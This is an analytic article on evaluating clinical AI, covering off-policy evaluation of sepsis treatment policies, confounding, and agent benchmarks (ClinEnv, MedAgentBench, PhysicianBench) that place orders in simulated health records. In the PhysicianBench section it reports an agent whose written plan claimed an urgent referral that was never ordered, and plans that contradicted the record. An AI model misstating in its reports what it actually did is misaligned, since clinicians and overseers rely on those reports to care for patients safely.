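### Estimating the value of an untried policy

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well a policy would do from the records of patients treated under a different one. Komorowski and colleagues used importance weighting, which gives each patient a weight

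w = Π π(a | s) / μ(a | s)

The product runs over all the steps of the stay. π(a | s) is the probability that the learned policy would choose the dose the patient actually received, and μ(a | s) is the probability that doctors would. The estimated value of the policy is the weighted average of the patients' final rewards, Σ wR / Σ w. A patient who happened to receive the recommended doses represents similar patients who did not.

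Suppose the policy recommends a single dose in each state, and doctors chose that dose 30% of the time at each of five steps. The chance that a patient received the recommended dose all five times is 0.3⁵, or 0.00243, which is about 24 patients in 10,000. Each of these patients has a weight of about 412, and the other 9,976 have a weight of zero. If five of the 24 died, the estimated mortality is 21%, but the true figure could plausibly be from 7% to 42%.

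To avoid discarding so many patients, Komorowski and colleagues evaluated a softened policy that chooses the recommended dose 99% of the time and some other dose 1% of the time. Every patient then gets some weight, but in the example the same 24 patients would still account for about 95% of the total.

Longer stays make this much worse. The Boston stays averaged about 14 steps, and if each step had a 30% chance of matching, only one patient in 21 million would match throughout. Real matches are more common because a stable patient often gets the same treatment, or none, for many steps in a row, so the patients who match are not typical.

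### Twenty-five patients out of 3,855

In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018), Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, including Komorowski, counted the matches for a very similar sepsis policy trained on the same Boston database. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 had a weight above zero. These patients' stays averaged 3.7 steps, compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that copied the doctors' most common choice in every state matched only 167 patients.

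One standard estimator ranked a policy of never giving either drug above all the others, including the doctors' own. The only patients whose treatment matches that policy are those who needed neither drug, and most of them survive.

In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter and colleagues (2019) raised the same objection to the AI Clinician, because its own evaluation usually rated no treatment above the doctors' care. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) agreed that the estimate for no treatment is biased toward healthy patients, but replied that the AI policy is quite different because it gives more vasopressor than doctors do. This is a fair answer to the charge that the AI Clinician merely learned to withhold treatment, but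 it doesn't show that the patients whose treatment matched the AI policy were typical, and the short stays that Gottesman and colleagues found suggest that they weren't.

The size of the estimated benefit is another reason for doubt. In the 128 hospitals, the doctors' policy had an estimated value of 56.9 and the AI policy 84.5. Gottesman and colleagues give an approximate conversion between value V and mortality m over T steps:

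V ≈ γᵀ · (100 − 200m)

With 14 steps, the doctors' 56.9 corresponds to a mortality of about 17%, close to the 16.4% of these patients who died in the hospital. The AI policy's 84.5 corresponds to a mortality between 1% and 2%. If the estimate comes mainly from short stays, the discount has less effect and the implied mortality could be as high as 8%, but that would still halve the number of deaths. Komorowski and colleagues note that all attempts to find new sepsis treatments in the previous 10 to 15 years had failed. A better mix of two old treatments is very unlikely to reduce deaths that much.

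Komorowski and colleagues also reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were closest to the recommended ones. Gottesman and colleagues found the same pattern for a policy that picks doses at random and for one that never treats, so it doesn't separately confirm the AI Clinician's recommendations. Sicker patients get larger doses and die more often, so almost any policy that recommends mostly small doses will appear to agree best with the care that survivors received.

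### Reasons that the record leaves out

Even with millions of matching patients, the estimate could be wrong if doctors based their choices on information that the record does not contain. The invented figures below are for 400 patients whom the program puts in the same state, although a doctor at the bedside could see that half were much sicker.

| Patients | Deaths on the low dose | Deaths on the high dose |
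|---|---|---|
| Less ill | 16 of 160 (10%) | 2 of 40 (5%) |
| Very ill | 20 of 40 (50%) | 64 of 160 (40%) |
| All in this state | 36 of 200 (18%) | 66 of 200 (33%) |

The high dose lowers mortality in both groups but appears to almost double it overall, because doctors gave it mainly to the very ill. An agent trained only on the bottom row will learn to recommend the low dose. Importance weighting can't correct this, since its weights come from the same recorded state.

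Gottesman and colleagues saw something similar in their own experiment. Their learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the most severely ill patients. Nearly all of these patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the program gave a higher rating to minimal treatment, which had rarely been tried.

Doctors also sometimes stop treatment because they no longer expect the patient to survive. An agent could treat these decisions as failed attempts at a cure. Komorowski and colleagues therefore excluded patients whose vasopressors had stopped by the end of the data and who died within the next 24 hours. The rule is sensible, but it uses the timing of death as a proxy for the doctors' intention and will miss some cases. The agent also received some information too early, because the data listed laboratory results at the time staff took the sample, before the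 doctors could have seen them.

The learned policy also depends on how patients are grouped into states. When Gottesman and colleagues grouped the same patients into 100 clusters several times, changing only the random starting point, the resulting policies recommended the same treatment as the first run's policy just 26% of the time.

Researchers can check such estimates by running the policy on simulated patients. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes an experiment with simulated sepsis patients in which importance weighting overestimated how well a learned policy would perform. The policy did poorly when it was run in the simulator.

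In their 2019 reply, Komorowski and colleagues defended their model with a simulation of their own. They generated 2.5 million patient courses under the doctors' policy, and 22.47% ended in death, compared with 22.5% in the data. This check showed that the model reproduces what happened under the doctors' doses, but it did not test whether the model predicts what would happen under other doses. The researchers also noted that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of patients had received the recommended dose, which leaves 237 states in which 5% or fewer had.

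The two sides disagreed less than their exchange suggests. In *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019) advise readers to ask whether the AI has all the information that influenced the doctors' decisions, how many patients the estimate actually depends on, and whether the policy would behave as intended in use. They conclude that learning from records is most reliable for refining existing practice. Three of the AI Clinician's developers, Komorowski, Celi and Faisal, co-wrote these guidelines, and in their reply they described the system as a proof of concept that was far from ready to dose patients.

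### What the reward measures

Jeter and colleagues also wanted the agent to account for short-term goals such as avoiding low blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues answered that treatments in several trials had improved blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels but worsened long-term survival. Survival is the better goal, but it makes learning harder because the agent must evaluate a dozen or more decisions from one result at the end.

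A reward can also reflect how ill the patient was to begin with. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) showed this using a Korean registry of stroke patients. The agent chose drugs to prevent further clots, once during acute treatment and once at discharge. With importance weighting, the estimate would have depended on the equivalent of only 94 of 44,894 patients, so Rhee used fitted Q-evaluation, which trains a second model to predict the total reward from each choice.

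With a reward based on disability after three months, the learned policy seemed slightly better than the physicians (p = 0.048). Adding a penalty for early deterioration made the result look very convincing (p = 0.0002). Rhee then adjusted the rewards for each patient's expected outcome given their condition on arrival, and the advantage shrank to a quarter of its size and was no longer statistically significant.

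A second test, on disability after one year in 35,744 patients, is easier to interpret. Rhee subtracted from each patient's disability score the score predicted from their condition on arrival. That prediction is the same whichever policy treats the patient, so in a sound evaluation the subtraction should not change the difference between the policies. But the learned policy's advantage fell from 0.0133 to −0.0004, so the original advantage apparently came from differences in how ill the patients were. Rhee estimates that the adjustment could remove up to about 27% of a real benefit, far too little to explain why the whole advantage disappeared.

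### When to start vasopressin

The most prominent successor to the AI Clinician addresses a narrower question, when to start vasopressin in patients with septic shock. These patients usually get norepinephrine first, and doctors may add vasopressin as a second vasopressor if blood pressure stays low. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (*JAMA*, 2025), Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues trained an agent to decide every hour whether to start vasopressin. They trained it on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals and tested it on 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals.

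| | Doctors | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median time after shock began | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Median norepinephrine dose at that point (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |

Importance weighting favored the rule. In a separate analysis that adjusted for recorded differences between patients, the odds of dying in the hospital were 19% lower when treatment agreed with the rule. Decisions about one drug are more manageable than choosing among the AI Clinician's 25 combinations. The test population was also large and varied, and the researchers looked hard for errors. For example, they checked whether agreement with the rule was associated with a meaningless outcome, whether a patient died in an odd- or even-numbered hour, and found no significant association.

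But the rule differs greatly from current practice, and estimates from records are least reliable for such rules. Among patients for whom both the rule and the doctors started vasopressin, the two start times fell in the same hour only 14% of the time. The benefit was also no longer statistically significant when the researchers used two-hour steps or gave every part of the reward equal weight. A real effect of the drug should not depend much on the length of the time step, although longer steps also blur the timing that the rule is meant to improve.

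Unrecorded reasons for treatment also remain a problem. Kalimouttou and colleagues calculate that an unrecorded factor could account for the whole result if it raised both the likelihood of following the rule and the risk of death by a little over 45%. Their data did not include the source of the infection or when doctors brought it under control, and either could plausibly have effects that large.

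The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a review of the study, notes that earlier randomized trials of vasopressin in sepsis did not find a significant reduction in deaths. Those trials did not test this rule, but they are a reason to expect a smaller benefit than the records suggest. Kalimouttou and colleagues did not test the rule on new patients and call for randomized trials before anyone uses it at the bedside. Randomly assigning patients to the rule or to usual care would remove most of the difficulties described so far, because the two groups would differ only by chance in how ill they were. HospiMedica's *AI helps optimize therapy selection and dosing for septic shock* reports that the team plans to introduce the model in real clinical settings.

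### Advice in difficult cases

A model that does well on average can still give poor advice in the cases where doctors most need help. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) evaluated another model for fluids and vasopressors on 6,928 patients. The model's policy was estimated, using importance weighting, to be better than the doctors' overall. But for patients with abnormal results in several organ systems, the estimate favored the doctors. Although the doctors' advantage in these cases was not statistically significant, the model did significantly worse in them than in the rest.

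The researchers then tried a different way of judging treatments that nobody had given. They wrote up six difficult cases, each with 14 to 16 possible treatments, and had five sepsis experts rate every option. 228 US critical-care physicians chose treatments for these cases, sometimes with the model's advice and sometimes without.

Without advice, the physicians picked a treatment the experts considered optimal 47.1% of the time. Physicians who saw the model's single recommended treatment did so 56.3% of the time, although always following the recommendation would have been optimal only 31.8% of the time. When the advice was poor, they often chose a treatment one step away from it, and those choices were much more likely to be optimal than choices further away.

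The 9-point improvement over unaided physicians was not statistically significant, so the experiment does not establish that the advice helped. But it shows that a model's own score can be a poor predictor of the results when doctors use it. The physicians were not treating real patients and typically spent under two minutes on each case, so they may have been more or less willing to follow the advice than they would be in intensive care.

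### ClinEnv: the doctors' decisions as the answer key

*ClinEnv*, published in June 2026, covers a much wider range of hospital medicine than sepsis alone. It contains 3,509 admissions, split into 9,297 decision stages, from MIMIC-IV, the Boston archive used in the chest pain study. A language model read each discharge note, listed the decisions that the doctors had made, and located each one in the patient's timeline. The evidence for each decision is what happened before it. The task in the last stage of every admission is to give the discharge diagnoses.

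The agent starts each stage without any new clinical information and can question four other agents, all run by a small OpenAI model:

- The patient agent describes symptoms and medical history in everyday language.
- The nurse agent reports vital signs, fluid balance and the drugs given.
- The laboratory agent returns test results, or reports that none exist if the test is not on record.
- The history agent supplies summaries of earlier hospital stays.

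The agent then submits its decisions. The environment specifies how many drugs, procedures or diagnoses to name. This makes the task easier than a doctor's, because a doctor also has to decide whether the patient needs a drug at all.

Before the next stage, the environment replaces the agent's decisions with those the doctors actually made, because the later results in the record reflect the doctors' treatment. If the agent stops a drug that the patient needs, the next stage will still show the patient taking it. ClinEnv therefore tests a series of separate decisions, and an agent never has to deal with the consequences of its own mistakes.

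### Scoring by code

For a drug decision, the agent has to choose the right action (start, stop, switch or adjust) and the right drug. A wrong action scores zero. Otherwise, the score depends on how closely the agent's drug is related to the right one in an international classification. The same drug scores 1, a drug from the same chemical subgroup 0.8, one from the same pharmacological class 0.6, and more distantly related drugs 0.3 or 0.1.

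For diagnoses and procedures, a program converts the agent's words into a billing code and compares it with the recorded code, including all the broader categories above each:

score = 2 × shared categories / (categories of the agent's code + categories of the recorded code)

If each code's chain has four categories, counting the code itself, and the two chains share the top three, the score is 2 × 3 / (4 + 4) = 0.75.

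The overall score is F1, which combines precision (the share of the agent's decisions that were right) with recall (the share of the doctors' decisions that the agent found). When the agent submits the requested number of decisions, precision and recall are equal, so F1 is the average credit per decision.

| Model | F1, all stages | F1, diagnosis stages | F1, management stages | Drug score | Share of key facts found |
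|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 43% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 21% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 33% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 18% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 14% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 21% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 14% |

Every model did much worse on management stages, which require a drug or a procedure, than on diagnoses, and drug decisions were the hardest. The models chose the right action for 53% to 73% of drug decisions but seldom named the drug the doctors had used. None of the seven is a current leading model, so the scores are weak evidence of how well today's best agents would do.

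The gap between 0.51 and 0.17 is partly due to differences in scoring. A diagnosis gets credit for being in the right broad category, but a drug decision with the wrong action gets none. The most common recorded diagnoses are also long-standing conditions such as high blood pressure, high cholesterol and diabetes, which the agent can often find in the patient's history. Deciding what to do next for a patient in the hospital is probably still harder than diagnosis, but these scores don't measure how much harder.

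### More questions, no better decisions

GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.21 at the first management stage to below 0.03 by the fourth. Its earlier errors can't explain the drop, because the environment had replaced them with the doctors' decisions. Over the same stages, the number of questions it asked rose from about four to more than 50, but most of the added questions produced no new information, and it still found only about 45% of the key facts.

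*ClinEnv* attributes the decline to weak reasoning about long records. That is plausible, but later decisions may also be harder for anyone to predict. The first decision of an admission often follows from the reason the patient came in, such as an endoscopy for suspected bleeding. By the fourth, the doctors may be choosing between several reasonable painkillers. No physicians worked through the same stages, so we cannot tell how far a competent doctor's score would have fallen.

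Across the seven models, those that found more of the key facts also made better decisions, with a correlation of 0.865. Across individual stages, the correlation was only 0.08. A likely explanation is that stronger models are better at both tasks, while finding more facts at a given stage does little to improve that stage's decision. Many of the facts the agents found may also have been irrelevant to the decision. Each information source held about 33 key facts on average, and many would not affect a choice such as which iron tablet to give. GPT-5.4 found 89% of the nurse's facts but only 25% of the laboratory's.

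### When a sound treatment scores zero

In one published case, a woman had chest pain and anemia. At the second stage, GPT-5.4 started ferrous sulfate, whereas the doctors had started ferrous gluconate. Both are common iron tablets and belong to the same chemical subgroup in the classification, so the answer would score 0.8 under the published rules.

The scoring is stricter when two treatments have different purposes. In another case, a patient had severe abdominal pain from a growing cyst in the pancreas and could not eat. The agent and the doctors chose different treatments, one starting intravenous fluids and the other hydromorphone, a strong painkiller. The agent scored zero, although such a patient may well need both.

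Errors in the environment can also penalize a reasonable answer. ClinEnv scores starting tramadol, another painkiller, as the correct decision at the anemic woman's third stage, but the nurse's information already listed tramadol at the first stage. An agent that noticed this might adjust the dose instead and score zero for choosing the wrong action. At the second stage, the patient and nurse agents told GPT-5.4 that they knew of no endoscopy, although the doctors had performed one at the first stage.

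Even with perfect data, good doctors would not score 1, because they often disagree. Suppose that four treatments are all acceptable for a patient, and that 40% of doctors would choose one, 30% another, 20% another and 10% the last. The chance that two doctors chosen at random agree is

0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.30

Without partial credit, a competent doctor would therefore score 0.30 on average against another competent doctor's record. An agent that always picked the most popular treatment would score 0.40, and one that found a fifth treatment better than all four would score zero. Training an agent on this score would teach it to imitate common practice, including common mistakes.

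The disagreement can be much wider than this. In the difficult sepsis cases, Sivaraman and colleagues found that unaided physicians chose an average of 7.7 different treatments for the same patient. *ClinEnv* argues that comparisons between models are still fair because all of them face the same cases. That holds if every model is marked down about equally for choosing sound alternatives to what the doctors did. But a model that tends to make the same choices as doctors in Boston would have an advantage over an equally good one that follows another country's guidelines.

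When experts rate every option, as in the sepsis experiment, more than one treatment can count as right for the same patient. Rating all of ClinEnv's drug and procedure decisions this way would take more than 7,000 separate reviews. Reviewing a random sample of a few hundred of the agents' answers that were marked wrong would be enough to estimate how many were sound alternatives and how many would have harmed the patient.

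## Placing orders in a simulated record system: MedAgentBench and PhysicianBench

An agent in ClinEnv only has to name a drug. In a hospital, it would also have to enter the order in the right patient's record, with the right code, dose and schedule. Two benchmarks from Stanford University, MedAgentBench and PhysicianBench, test whether agents can place orders in a simulated record system. Jonathan Chen, MedAgentBench's senior author, calls entering orders directly "a much higher bar for autonomy" in *Stanford benchmarks AI agents in healthcare* (Becker's Hospital Review).

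### From instruction to stored order

Both benchmarks use FHIR, which divides a record into structured entries called resources. An Observation holds a laboratory result or vital sign, a Condition holds a diagnosis, a MedicationRequest holds a drug order, and a ServiceRequest holds an order for a test or referral. Standard codes identify the contents, so a program can find a potassium result whatever the local laboratory calls the test. The major vendors of record systems support FHIR, which should make it easier to move an agent from a simulated system to a real one.

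An agent reads with a GET request, which returns matching entries and leaves the record unchanged, so a read that seems to have failed is safe to repeat. It writes with a POST request, which creates a new entry. Repeating a write is riskier because, if the first attempt went through, the patient now has two orders for the same drug.

One of the tasks that Jiang, Black and colleagues (2025) describe in *MedAgentBench* involves both kinds of request. A clinician asks the agent to check a patient's latest potassium level and order a supplement if it is low. The hospital supplies the codes and a dosing rule, which is 10 mEq by mouth for every 0.1 mEq/L below the threshold, here taken as 3.5. The full sequence has five steps:

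1. **Find the patient.** If the clinician gives only a name and date of birth, the agent searches the Patient entries for the record number. A search by name alone might return several people.
2. **Find the latest result.** The agent requests this patient's Observations with the code for potassium, 2823-3, and compares their dates. The first result in the list is not always the newest.
3. **Decide.** If the level is 3.2, it is 0.3 below the threshold, so the dose is 30 mEq. If the level is 3.6, the agent should order nothing.
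4. **Compose the order.** The agent writes a MedicationRequest with the patient, drug code, dose, unit, route and date. A server may reject an order with a missing field, but a dose of 300 mEq is as well formed as one of 30.
5. **Check it.** The agent reads the patient's orders again to confirm that the new one is there, only once and with the right dose.

MedAgentBench doesn't save agents' orders to the record, so it can't test the last step, in which an agent checks that its order is there. Saving orders would mean restarting the server for each task, which takes about 90 seconds, so Jiang and colleagues send it only read requests. When an agent writes an order, the environment checks that the text is in a readable format, reports success and keeps the order for grading. An agent that looked for its order in the record would not find it, and might sensibly place it again. PhysicianBench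 avoids this problem by giving each task its own server, which stores what the agent writes.

### Short tasks with the rules supplied

Two internal-medicine physicians wrote MedAgentBench's 300 tasks, which fall into ten categories. Some require the agent to find a single result or the average blood sugar over a day, and others require it to record a blood pressure or order a test, drug or referral. Half of the tasks require only reading the record. The record contains 785,207 entries for 100 Stanford patients, with shifted dates and invented names. The agent has one attempt at each task, with at most eight rounds of requests.

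The best model in the original study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, completed 209 of the 300 tasks. It succeeded at 85% of the reading tasks but only 54% of those that required writing. It completed all 90 one-step tasks but only 21 of the 90 that took three or more steps. Most other models were also better at reading than writing, and Jiang and colleagues suggested starting with uses that only retrieve information, which is an argument for read-only access. *FHIR-AgentBench* (Lee, Bach and colleagues, 2026) tests reading alone, with 2,931 clinical questions about FHIR records.

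Many of the early failures were formatting errors rather than medical mistakes. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave an invalid response in 54% of cases, often because it wrapped its request in extra formatting. Other models answered with a full sentence when the program required a number. A hospital's software could correct some of these errors automatically, so the 2025 scores probably understate how well the models could do the tasks.

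Newer models do much better:

| Model | How it used the record | Tasks | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 (2025) | FHIR requests | 300 | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | FHIR requests | 300 | 89.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | FHIR requests | 300 | 91.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | FHIR requests | 300 | 93.7% |
| Cura 1T (medical) | FHIR requests | 300 | 94.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Mouse and keyboard | 300 | 87.0% |
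| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Mouse and keyboard | 30 | 90.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Mouse and keyboard | 30 | 96.7% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | Mouse and keyboard | 30 | 100% |

The 2026 scores for FHIR requests come from *Cura 1T* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2026), which describes a medical model of the same name built on Kimi-K2.6. Kimi-K2.6 itself scored 84.7%. It often chose the right clinical action but wrote an entry that the system rejected for a missing field or a wrong code. One round of training on invented examples of such entries raised the score to 94.3%. The released version, which also had to do well on other tests, scored 94.0%. It beat Claude Opus 4.8 by one task, and its developers used scores on this benchmark to decide which versions to keep.

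The mouse-and-keyboard scores come from *MedUIGym* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), whose agents work from screenshots of a simulated record system. GPT-6.1 Terra's perfect score covers only 30 tasks, so its true success rate could plausibly be as low as 88%. How an agent uses the record can also matter as much as the choice of model. GLM-5.3-Flash completed 53% of a sample of MedAgentBench tasks through FHIR requests and 80% on screen, but working on screen lowered its scores on most of the other benchmarks Qiao and colleagues tried.

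Current models can therefore handle most short orders when given the codes and the dosing rule, but this skill does not always carry over to similar tasks. On a sample of 30 tasks from the follow-up benchmark, MedAgentBench v2, GPT-6.1 Terra completed 26, Gemini 3.6 Flash nine and Claude Sonnet 5.5 eight. Adding memory may help. According to *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests for language models, a memory component raised GPT-4.1's success rate from 91% to 98% in the v2 study. The memory drew on tasks the model had previously failed, so the gain may come largely from learning the benchmark's conventions.

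### PhysicianBench: working out what to order

In MedAgentBench's potassium task, the agent follows a dosing rule and doesn't have to make the medical decision. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) requires the agent to make such decisions itself. Its tasks are based on real electronic consultations, in which a primary care doctor sends a question to a specialist, who reads the patient's record and replies in writing. The benchmark has 100 tasks across 21 specialties, built from 185 candidate cases.

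The agent receives a role, a date, a patient's record number and a list of what to deliver. It can search nine kinds of record data and save a written plan. It can also create appointments, messages, and orders for drugs, tests and referrals. A task takes 27 requests on average, and the agent has up to 100 rounds.

Each task has between five and nine checkpoints, 670 in all, and the agent completes the task only if it passes every one. Liu and colleagues use three kinds of grader:

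- A program searches the server for the expected order and checks details such as the drug, dose and frequency. It ignores entries that existed before the task began.
- For a calculated value, such as a stroke risk score, a program works out the right answer from the record. A language model finds the agent's answer in its written plan, and the program compares the two.
- An AI grader judges reasoning and written plans against a detailed rubric.

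Checking what the agent actually stored provides the strongest evidence. But a program that looks for one correct order may miss a second, harmful one, and AI graders can miss unsafe orders too.

Eleven physicians reviewed the tasks, usually over at least two rounds. Most were internists rather than specialists in the relevant field, so they checked that each task matched the original specialist's answer, was safe, and was consistent with the record. Each reference answer is still mainly one specialist's opinion. As with ClinEnv, no physicians attempted the tasks for comparison.

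### A missed diagnosis and a missing referral

In one task, a 69-year-old woman with adrenal insufficiency writes to her clinic about fatigue, a poor appetite, a fast heartbeat and unstable blood pressure. Her adrenal glands make too little cortisol, so she takes 15 mg of hydrocortisone a day to replace it, the bottom of the usual range of 15 to 25 mg. The agent has to gather her data, recognize that the dose may be too low, propose a new one, order a cardiology referral, plan for what to do if she doesn't improve, and write all this up without giving unsafe advice.

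The patient had secondary adrenal insufficiency, in which the adrenal glands are healthy but the signal from the pituitary gland is too weak. Steroid eye drops and opioids had caused it. Claude Opus 4.6 retrieved her diagnoses, drugs and laboratory results, but concluded from a high level of the hormone renin that she had the primary form, in which the adrenal glands fail. It therefore recommended fludrocortisone, which replaces the hormone aldosterone. Patients with the secondary form still make aldosterone, and the drug can lower potassium and raise blood pressure, which was already high in this patient.

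The agent's plan also called for an urgent cardiology referral, but the agent never ordered it. Anyone reading the plan would reasonably assume that the referral had been ordered. The agent passed two of the six checkpoints.

Missing orders like this were the main type of ordering failure for both Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, the two models whose errors Liu and colleagues examined most closely. Completely wrong conclusions were rare. More often, the agent had the right general approach but left out a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning. Claude Opus 4.6 also sometimes contradicted the record. In one plan, it said a patient was not taking an acid-reducing drug when the record listed pantoprazole. GPT-5.5 made 42 requests per task on average, compared with 25 for Claude Opus 4.6, and reported facts from the record accurately more often.

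Across all the models, about half of the failed checkpoints tested clinical reasoning, 19% tested orders, 18% documentation and 12% data retrieval. Liu and colleagues conclude that reasoning is the main bottleneck. But these shares also depend on how many checkpoints of each kind the benchmark has. Three of the six checkpoints in the adrenal task test reasoning. If the rest of the benchmark has a similar mix, the agents failed reasoning checkpoints at about the same rate as the other kinds.

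### How small errors add up

GPT-5.5 was the best of the 12 models that Liu and colleagues tested, and it completed 46.3% of the tasks. A simple calculation shows how an agent can do most steps correctly and still fail more than half of its tasks. There are 6.7 checkpoints per task on average. If an agent passes each one with probability p and its errors are independent, then

chance of completing a task = p^6.7

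With p = 0.89, the result is 0.46. To complete 90% of tasks, the agent would have to pass 98.4% of the checkpoints.

In practice, one mistake often causes others. Most of the documentation failures that Liu and colleagues examined in GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 followed from an earlier error, such as the wrong type of adrenal insufficiency being carried into the written plan. When errors cluster in the same tasks, more tasks have none, so GPT-5.5 could have completed 46% of the tasks while passing fewer than 89% of the checkpoints.

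*MedHarnessBench* (Tang and Wang, 2026) reran the same tasks and found that GPT-5.5 completed about 80% of the intermediate steps. If errors were independent, a model with that step completion rate would complete only 23% of tasks.

An agent also has more opportunities to forget what it has read during a long task. Stanford Medicine's *The 1 Trillion Problem AI Still Can't Yet Solve* (2026) describes a study of administrative work in which agents lost track of important information and often failed to use the notepad researchers had given them to record it.

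Checking its work could help an agent complete many more tasks. If an agent that passes 89% of checkpoints found and corrected half of its errors, its pass rate would rise to 94.5%. Its task success would rise from 46% to 68%, again assuming that checkpoints are independent. Tang and Wang found that agents seldom check their work well. They scored eight agents from 0 to 1 on whether each agent confirmed the facts behind an important action and then confirmed its effect. On PhysicianBench, no agent scored above 0.47 for checking, while seven of the eight scored at least 0.72 for carrying out the required actions.

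Tang and Wang then added software that tracks the agent's progress, monitors its actions and prompts it to verify them. This raised GPT-5.5's estimated chance of completing a task at least once in three runs from 38% to 45%. Its verification score rose only from 0.46 to 0.50, so better checking may explain little of the gain. In a separate comparison on 20 of the tasks, the estimated chance rose from 31% to 72%, which shows that small samples can be misleading.

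### Success once and success every time

Liu and colleagues ran every model three times on each task. If every task had the same chance p of success and the runs were independent, the chance of succeeding in all three would be p³, and the chance of succeeding at least once would be 1 − (1 − p)³. For GPT-5.5's 46.3%, these come to 10% and 85%. The actual results were less extreme:

| Model | Average success in one run | Tasks solved at least once in three runs | Tasks solved in all three runs |
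|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46.3% | 62 of 100 | 28 of 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.7% | 47 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 29.3% | 43 | 18 |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.7% | 43 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.0% | 39 | 9 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (open) | 18.7% | 33 | 6 |
| Kimi-K2.6 (open) | 17.0% | 32 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.0% | 12 | 3 |

The third column follows from the paper's published figures but does not appear in the paper. For "at least once", Liu and colleagues report a lower number, 57.4% for GPT-5.5, because they estimate the chance of at least one success in three future runs. They treat a task that the model solved in one of three runs as having a one-in-three chance of success per run, which gives about a 70% chance of at least one success in three runs. The only counts that fit all of GPT-5.5's figures are 28 tasks solved three times, 21 twice, 13 once and 38 never.

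A hospital would find the 38 consistent failures easier to manage than the 34 tasks with mixed results. If an agent always fails at a certain kind of task, testing will reveal it and the hospital can leave that work to its staff. If results are mixed, one successful trial is only weak evidence that the agent will succeed again. When GPT-5.5 completed a task in one run, it had about a 76% chance of completing it in another.

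Success in at least one of several runs is useful only if someone can identify the successful run, preferably before the failed ones have placed orders in the record. The gap between solving a task at least once and solving it every time grows with more attempts. Qiao and colleagues ran GLM-5.3-Flash 16 times on a sample of tasks from nine benchmarks. Its average success rate in a single run was 45.4%. It solved 78.8% of the tasks at least once, but only 11.3% every time.

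Scores also vary between research teams. GPT-5.5 scored 57.4% in the original study but 38.0%, estimated the same way, when Tang and Wang reran the test without added software. GPT-5.4 fell less, from 37.7% to 33.0%. The cause is unclear, but the two teams used different software around the models, and Tang and Wang limited the length of each response. A hospital that runs a model with the hospital's own software should therefore measure the success rate again.

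A model's score on short orders can be a poor predictor of its performance on long tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 91.3% of MedAgentBench's tasks but only 6.0% of PhysicianBench's. Newer models also struggled when Qiao and colleagues had them do the long tasks on screen. GPT-6.1 Terra completed one of ten, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash completed none. The agents were limited to 100 mouse and keyboard actions, and a search that takes one FHIR request may take several clicks. These scores are therefore not comparable with GPT-5.5's 46.3% and are weak evidence of what the newer models could do through FHIR.

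### When the record is wrong

An agent can follow every step correctly and still harm the patient if the record is wrong. Research datasets tend to contain fewer such faults than hospital records. Jiang and colleagues removed diagnoses with missing details, assumed a quantity of one when a procedure listed none, and left out drugs taken only as needed. These choices make grading more reliable but remove some of the situations in which an agent should stop and ask.

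The most basic error is using the wrong patient's data. Two patients may share a name, or a clerk may have filed one person's result in another's record. PhysicianBench rarely tests for this error because each task's server holds the record prepared for that task. Agents that work on screen have more opportunities to make such mistakes. In a study by Qiao and colleagues, GPT-6.1 Terra reviewed GLM-5.3-Flash's work on 601 tasks and found that the agent had acted on the wrong record or the wrong control, such as a button or text field, in 98 of them. Many of these mistakes were harmless, and the count depends on another model's judgment.

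Medication lists go out of date because a drug order can stay active after the patient has stopped taking the drug. In FHIR, a MedicationRequest shows that someone ordered a drug, not that the patient takes it. An agent that treats the "active" orders as the patient's current medications may warn about an interaction with a drug the patient stopped last year, or miss an interaction with a drug that another clinic prescribed. Asking the patient is often safest, but PhysicianBench has no simulated patient to ask.

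Clinicians often start a new note by copying an old one, so a mistaken diagnosis can appear in ten notes even though only one doctor made it. An agent that treats these as ten independent confirmations will be far too certain of the diagnosis. PhysicianBench probably contains less of this copying than a hospital record, because its designers had a language model reword every note to protect privacy. They also deleted some diagnoses and drugs at random and added plausible ones that were irrelevant to the task. These changes add clutter, but they don't test whether an agent can resolve a contradiction that affects treatment.

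A magnesium level of 0.8 is normal in millimoles per liter but dangerously low in milligrams per deciliter, so an agent should look for the unit or the laboratory's normal range before it orders a supplement. However, the range can also cause mistakes. In one of Qiao and colleagues' tasks, the chart recorded 30 breaths per minute, which is fast, but GLM-5.3-Flash reported 18, the upper limit of the normal range printed with the measurement.

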